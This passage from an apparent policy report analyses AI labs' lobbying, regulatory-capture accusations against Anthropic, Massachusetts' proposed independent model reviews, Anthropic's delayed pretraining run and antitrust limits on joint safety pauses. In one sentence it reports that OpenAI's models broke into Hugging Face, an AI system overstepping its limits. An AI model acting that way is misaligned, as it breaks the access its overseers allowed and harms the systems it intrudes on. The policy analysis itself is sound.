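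Lobbying also takes up senior people's time, which is closer to Baumol's concern with talent, but no lab publishes how its senior people divide their time.

### How a small campaign could reduce safety work

Lobbying can reduce a lab's safety spending even when the two don't compete for the same money. In the worked model, the lab had no fixed budget but still spent less on safety when it could lobby.

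Federal pre-emption of state rules could reduce safety work across the industry. As a hypothetical example, suppose state rules would lead six labs to spend an extra $50 million a year each on safety work, or $300 million in total. A $40 million campaign that raised the chance of pre-emption by 20 percentage points would reduce expected safety spending by $60 million a year for as long as the federal law lasted. Over five years, the reduction would be $300 million, more than seven times the cost of the campaign. The reduction would be much smaller if labs could satisfy the state rules with documents, because those rules would have led to much less safety work.

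By the same calculation, a campaign of that size that saved a good rule would add more to safety than spending the $40 million directly on research. Anthropic could defend its donations on these grounds if the rules it supports are good and don't mainly hurt its competitors.

### What lobbying earns

Estimates of the return on lobbying vary widely. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) studied a 2004 American law that briefly let multinational companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. Companies that had lobbied for the law saved more than $220 in tax for every dollar they spent on lobbying. Treating all of that saving as a return on lobbying assumes that Congress would certainly have rejected the tax break otherwise. Companies that hadn't lobbied could also use the lower rate.

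The economist Karam Kang (2016) studied federal energy legislation from 2007 and 2008 and found that lobbying had a very small effect on the chance that a bill became law. But the bills were worth so much to energy companies that lobbying still returned more than 130 percent on average. This seems a good guide to AI, where a rule may cost a lab far more than a campaign against it. If a lab expects a rule to cost it $1 billion, a $10 million campaign breaks even by lowering the chance of the rule by one percentage point.

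Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked in 2003 why companies don't spend more if the returns are so high. They concluded that campaign donations explain very little of how legislators vote, compared with party, the legislators' own beliefs and what their voters want. The November results are consistent with that conclusion, as is the low rank that donations received in the interviews by Wei and colleagues.

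Donations may still help donors meet senior officials. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016), an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told a random selection of them that the people attending were donors. Senior officials in those offices were three to four times as likely to take part. Spending in safe seats could therefore be worthwhile for an AI company even if it changes no election result, because the company can explain in private meetings which clause it wants removed.

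### Informing legislators or seeking an advantage

Whether a meeting with a legislator is rent-seeking depends on what happens in it. A lab engineer who tells the legislator that a proposed test can't detect the danger it targets is providing information that few others have. A company that asks for a lower fine provides no new information about the danger. The request may still be reasonable, but the company gains from a lower fine whether or not the public does.

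The subjects that labs report lobbying on give a first indication of how much of it is rent-seeking. Lobbying on defence procurement is mostly about winning contracts, and lobbying on copyright is largely about the cost of training data. Cybersecurity and safety standards leave more room for technical advice. Export controls are a mixed case, since limits on selling advanced chips to China may protect national security and also hold back Anthropic's and OpenAI's Chinese competitors.

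Election spending gives legislators almost no information about AI. It rewards or threatens them, whichever side pays for it. This is also true of Public First's $15 million for Bores, even though the group supports safety rules. How much that spending helps the public, and how much Leading the Future's campaign against the rules hurts it, depends on whether the rules would prevent harm.

Legislators could make rent-seeking easier to identify by requiring companies to publish the amendments they ask for. Microsoft's requests on the EU code became public partly through a German lobby register. American disclosure forms show that Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying in three months, but they don't show the wording it wanted Congress to change.

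## When a leading lab asks for stricter rules

Several companies in the earlier cases supported rules that would bind them, and Anthropic has done so most often. Its critics say it wants these rules because they would hurt its competitors. Baumol's categories are hardest to apply to such a company, because a campaign for stricter rules can both make a catastrophe less likely and protect the company's market.

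### The charge against Anthropic

George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, although governments sometimes impose it on them. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", which readers now associate with it.

The economist Bruce Yandle used laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays to explain how regulation that serves private interests wins public support. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and leading developers as the bootleggers. It adds that such alliances need not be cynical, since people in an industry may share the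 advocates' concerns.

The bootlegger gains by what economists call raising rivals' costs. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large company's cost of serving each customer and $3 to its smaller competitors' cost, and the market price rises by $2. The large company earns $1 more per customer and its competitors earn $1 less. The large company would have reason to campaign for this rule, even though it raises its own costs.

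David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made a similar accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. He said the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. He repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving the post. He warned that new models would queue for government approval, as Americans queue for driving licences, while Chinese developers carried on without such limits (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

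Sacks has an interest too. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* describes him as a venture capitalist, and people who invest in start-ups often gain from light regulation. These interests don't make his accusation or Anthropic's warnings wrong.

### Anthropic's reply

A week after the first accusation, Anthropic's chief executive replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He said that California's SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He slightly overstated the exemption, since SB 53 also puts a few duties on smaller frontier developers. He also argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because tens of thousands of them were its customers. In August 2026 he went further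 and said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage.

The exemption is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic is trying to crush start-ups with paperwork. But Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. One possible reason is that large customers could ask an exempt start-up for the same safety documents they get from a big lab.

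Exemptions based on size also don't help a large rival with a different business model. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers who let anyone download their models often can't monitor how people use them. A rule requiring such monitoring would cost Anthropic little, because it runs its models on servers it controls, but Meta might be unable to comply for the models it has released. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for downloadable models, so the wording of any monitoring duty would be a good test of whether Anthropic means it.

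### Safety rules that favoured some firms

In *Predation through Regulation* (1985; published in a journal in 1987), Bartel and Thomas studied how American workplace safety and pollution rules affected manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978. They measured regulation by safety fines and spending on pollution control. They tested whether its effect on wages and profits depended on an industry's plant size, how many of its workers had union contracts, and how many worked in the Northeast and Midwest.

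Regulation was associated with lower wages in industries with very small plants and higher wages in industries with large ones. Plant size had a weak effect on profits, which stopped growing at about 205 workers per plant. Unions had a larger effect on profits. At the average level of regulation, moving from no union coverage to the highest coverage raised an industry's estimated return on assets by 12.8 percent.

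Bartel and Thomas suggest that safety rules made non-union plants pay for precautions that their unionised competitors already took. They also found that inspectors enforced the rules more intensively against non-union firms. Anthropic may resemble the unionised plants because it already tests its models and publishes safety documents, so a law requiring both would cost it less than it would cost a lab that does neither. Exempting small companies would not remove this advantage over other large labs.

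The study compares industries, so it can't show which individual firms gained. Bartel and Thomas were also less confident in their profit data than in their wage data. They call the rules predatory but concede that their argument is incomplete, because they did not weigh the costs against the injuries and pollution that the rules prevented.

The economist Sam Peltzman draws a more moderate conclusion than Stigler. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes his view that rules which improve health or safety overall can still reduce competition. For example, it is easier for large drug companies than for small ones to afford the proof that new medicines are safe and effective, and the 2010 American banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave the market.

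The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, had a similar effect after enforcement began in May 2018. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked the outside technology companies that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring visitors. One week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15 percent, and the market was 17 percent more concentrated. Websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, and Google and Facebook accounted for most of the increase in concentration. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, which followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, also found that Google gained market share while most suppliers lost it.

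By the end of 2018, overall concentration had returned to its earlier level, but concentration in advertising was still 6.3 percent higher. This doesn't prove the effect was harmless or temporary, because European regulators issued few fines that year and websites may have gone back to smaller suppliers once they saw that the risk was low. Use of such suppliers had also been growing for years, so it is hard to say what would have happened without the law.

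In this case customers favoured the large companies, perhaps because a well-known supplier seemed less likely to get them into legal trouble. A bank choosing an AI model might likewise prefer one with a published outside review. A start-up that the law exempted from such a review could then lose the contract because it didn't have one.

### How to tell the motives apart

A company's statements are poor evidence of its motives, since a rent-seeker would also talk about safety. Its behaviour tells us more:

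| Test | If it mainly wants an advantage | If it mainly fears the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays most? | Its rivals do | It pays as much as its rivals, or more |
| Does it accept new duties for itself? | It supports what it already does | It supports rules that would change what it does |
| What if the rule becomes more costly? | It drops its support | It keeps its support |
| Does it bear costs that no rule requires? | Only if customers, investors or recruits reward it | Even without such a reward |

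A careful company can fail the first two tests innocently, because it may already have taken the precautions it recommends. The last two tests are more informative, but legislators often can't apply them until after they vote.

### The Massachusetts evaluators

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill that would require leading labs to have their frontier models independently reviewed for catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that the findings would be public, but the state couldn't use them to halt development. The reviewers would judge a model's dangers independently of the developer's guidelines, while Illinois requires only a yearly check that a lab follows its own safety framework and the law. According to CFi.CN's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), the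 Massachusetts rules would apply to labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carry fines of up to $3 million.

Anthropic calls the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Google and OpenAI oppose it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI wants other states to copy Illinois instead. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it.

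The proposal may never become law. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that the House passed its own version of the bill without any rules for frontier AI. Negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to agree on a text since July 30. The bill will die if the chambers don't pass an agreed text by January 5, 2027.

If each review cost $5 million, three a year would cost $15 million. That is 0.02 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which was reportedly running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, and 3 percent of the revenue of a lab just above the $500 million threshold. The proposal could therefore hold back a new competitor that had just crossed the threshold. It would do little to hurt Anthropic's most important rivals, OpenAI and Google, which can easily afford the reviews.

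The second test gives a mixed result. In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. The Massachusetts reviews would probably change less there than at a lab without such evaluators. But Anthropic can now choose to end outside review, and the law would remove that choice. The law would also make the findings public, so a damning review could drive away customers or help people who sue Anthropic.

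Anthropic has also moved toward supporting stricter rules, which is unexpected for a company trying to avoid costs. In 2024 it asked California to drop much of the supervision in SB 1047 that applied before any harm occurred. Two years later, it supported more frequent outside checks than SB 1047 would have required. But in early 2025 its revenue was running at only about $1 billion a year, and $15 million of reviews would have taken 1.5 percent of that. Anthropic may have become more willing to accept rules because they became cheap for a company of its size. It may also have become more worried as models grew more capable. We can't tell from its record on this kind of rule which explanation is right.

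A rule whose cost grows with the company would be a better test. Amodei's essay proposes two such rules. One would let the government block the release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The other would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build its successors. Either could cost a leading lab far more than an evaluator's fee. But proposing them in an essay costs almost nothing, so the real test will be whether the lab still supports them if legislators write them into a bill.

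Beale (2026), in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, reports that some Anthropic employees also gave their own money to candidates and political committees in Massachusetts while legislators considered the rules. The gifts are weak evidence of the company's motives, because employees who feared a catastrophe and employees who wanted to protect their shares could have given to the same candidates.

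### The delayed training run

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and called the delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

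No law required this delay, so it is relevant to the fourth test. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). They think this estimate may be slightly too low. They expect a longer delay from another of Anthropic's commitments, an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. They estimate that continuing this practice as AI took over more of the research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

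These forecasts measure how much time the public gains before AI becomes more dangerous, while the fourth test measures what the company gives up. If the next model would add $500 million a month to Anthropic's revenue, releasing it six weeks late would lose the company about $700 million, even if later models arrived almost on schedule. The forecasts also leave out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. Better protection against theft could prevent a disaster without delaying any capability.

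Anthropic had taken other costly steps. Fortune (2026) reports that from April Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work and blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Moving people from products to security is better evidence for this report's question than an essay, because it shows effort going into safety work.

OpenAI has also borne such costs. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI therefore also gets credit on the fourth test, even though it opposes the Massachusetts reviews. A lab can be willing to spend money on safety but object to an outsider setting the amount.

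Voluntary caution can also be profitable. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic attracts recruits through its responsible practices, then asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose it. He says other companies become much more interested in a practice once a few candidates have cited it. If he is right, Anthropic recovers part of what it spends on caution by attracting talent. A delay that makes the company look responsible may therefore pass the fourth test less clearly than it seems to, although recruits and customers would have to value the delay highly to offset a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars.

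### Agreeing to slow down together

A lab that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so even a cautious lab has a reason to prefer an agreement or a law. American antitrust law is an obstacle to an agreement, because competitors who agree to delay their products look much like a cartel. Ball warns that labs could face legal risk even for sharing safety research directly with one another.

Antitrust law is more lenient toward joint lobbying. Since a 1961 Supreme Court decision, competitors have generally been free to campaign together for legislation, even if it would hurt other companies. Labs can therefore work together to weaken a safety rule with little legal risk, while an agreement to test their models for longer might be challenged in court. Baumol would see this difference in legal risk as part of the payoffs that a legislature could change.

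Gold reported in October 2026 that AI labs were talking about antitrust in Washington. They may want permission to cooperate on safety, or they may want the government to act against a larger rival.

An exemption for safety agreements could help labs limit competition as well as improve safety. If every lab delayed its next model by three months, each could keep selling its current one without facing a better competitor, and customers might pay more. An exemption limited to security threats, test results and government-approved pauses would be harder to abuse than one that covered any agreement the labs called a safety measure. It should not cover agreements about prices or customers, and labs should have to publish what they agree.

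Ball would instead have the government authorise private bodies to certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. These bodies could also pass safety information from one lab to another. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. This liability shield would have a stronger condition than the one in the bill that failed in Illinois. Its value would depend on how strict the private bodies were, and they would be competing for the labs' business.

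R Street also prefers competing private bodies, arguing that those that approve unsafe models will lose credibility. It cites credit-rating agencies as an example of private assurance. The example is awkward because, before the 2008 financial crisis, these agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed, and they were paid by the banks that issued those securities. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had the same conflict of interest, because the factories they audited picked them.

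### Safety as an argument against oversight

In 2025 the researchers Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge raised the opposite worry, that companies use the language of AI safety to avoid oversight. A lab could do this by presenting its own precautions as a substitute for outside control, or by arguing that a rule would make the world less safe. This can be harder to recognise than ordinary lobbying, because the company may really be taking the precautions.

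OpenAI's case against the Massachusetts proposal could be an example. It warned that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that might protect people against the risks legislators feared. This could be true, since a model that finds flaws in software helps defenders fix them. But it can also help attackers, which is a good reason to have someone outside the company examine it. The reviewers' findings couldn't stop development, so OpenAI would need to explain why a review would delay a release.

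OpenAI was delaying work for safety reasons at the time. Two days before Ryan's article appeared, Kahn reported that the company had tightened its controls partly because its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI evidently accepted that a delay can be worthwhile when it makes the decision itself. In September it supported a California bill on independent safety assessments, so it does not oppose all outside assessment. Its objection in Massachusetts may be to how often the reviews happen and how much they examine.

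Anthropic has also used safety to argue against oversight, as when it objected to a new California agency in 2024. Its objections were reasonable, and in making them it also favoured letting companies write their own safety plans.

One way to check such an argument is to ask what the lab would accept instead. If a lab says reviews every 120 days are too slow for urgent security models, it could propose giving those models to selected defenders during the review. A lab that rejects every form of outside review, each time for a different safety reason, is probably trying to avoid oversight.

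### What sincerity changes

Baumol assumes that entrepreneurs pursue private gain, so applying his theory doesn't require settling whether Anthropic is sincere. If a law makes a lab richer because the lab is safer than its rivals, the law directs the pursuit of gain toward productive activity, as Baumol wanted. Evidence that Anthropic would profit from a rule is therefore not an argument against the rule.

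R Street goes too far in the other direction when it says that an alliance of bootleggers and Baptists has the same results whether or not the industry is sincere. It is right that sincerity doesn't reduce a small competitor's costs, but the results also include any accidents the rule prevents, which Bartel and Thomas left out of their calculation too. A testing rule that slightly reduced competition and greatly reduced the chance of a catastrophe would be worth having, whoever lobbied for it. If the same rule prevented nothing, lobbying for it would be unproductive in Baumol's sense, even if everyone involved meant well.

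Sincerity matters more for predicting what a company will do next. A lab that supports a rule only because it is cheap to follow will try to weaken it once it becomes expensive, and by then the regulator may depend on that lab's advice. Legislators can guard against this by writing the rule as if its supporters were bootleggers. Massachusetts legislators, for instance, could have the state choose the evaluators and charge each lab a share of its revenue instead of a flat fee. At 0.02 percent, Anthropic would pay about $13 million a year and a lab at the threshold would pay $100,000, so the largest labs would cover most of the cost of reviewing the smallest. Anthropic's continued support for the proposal with these changes would be better evidence of its motives than its statements so far.
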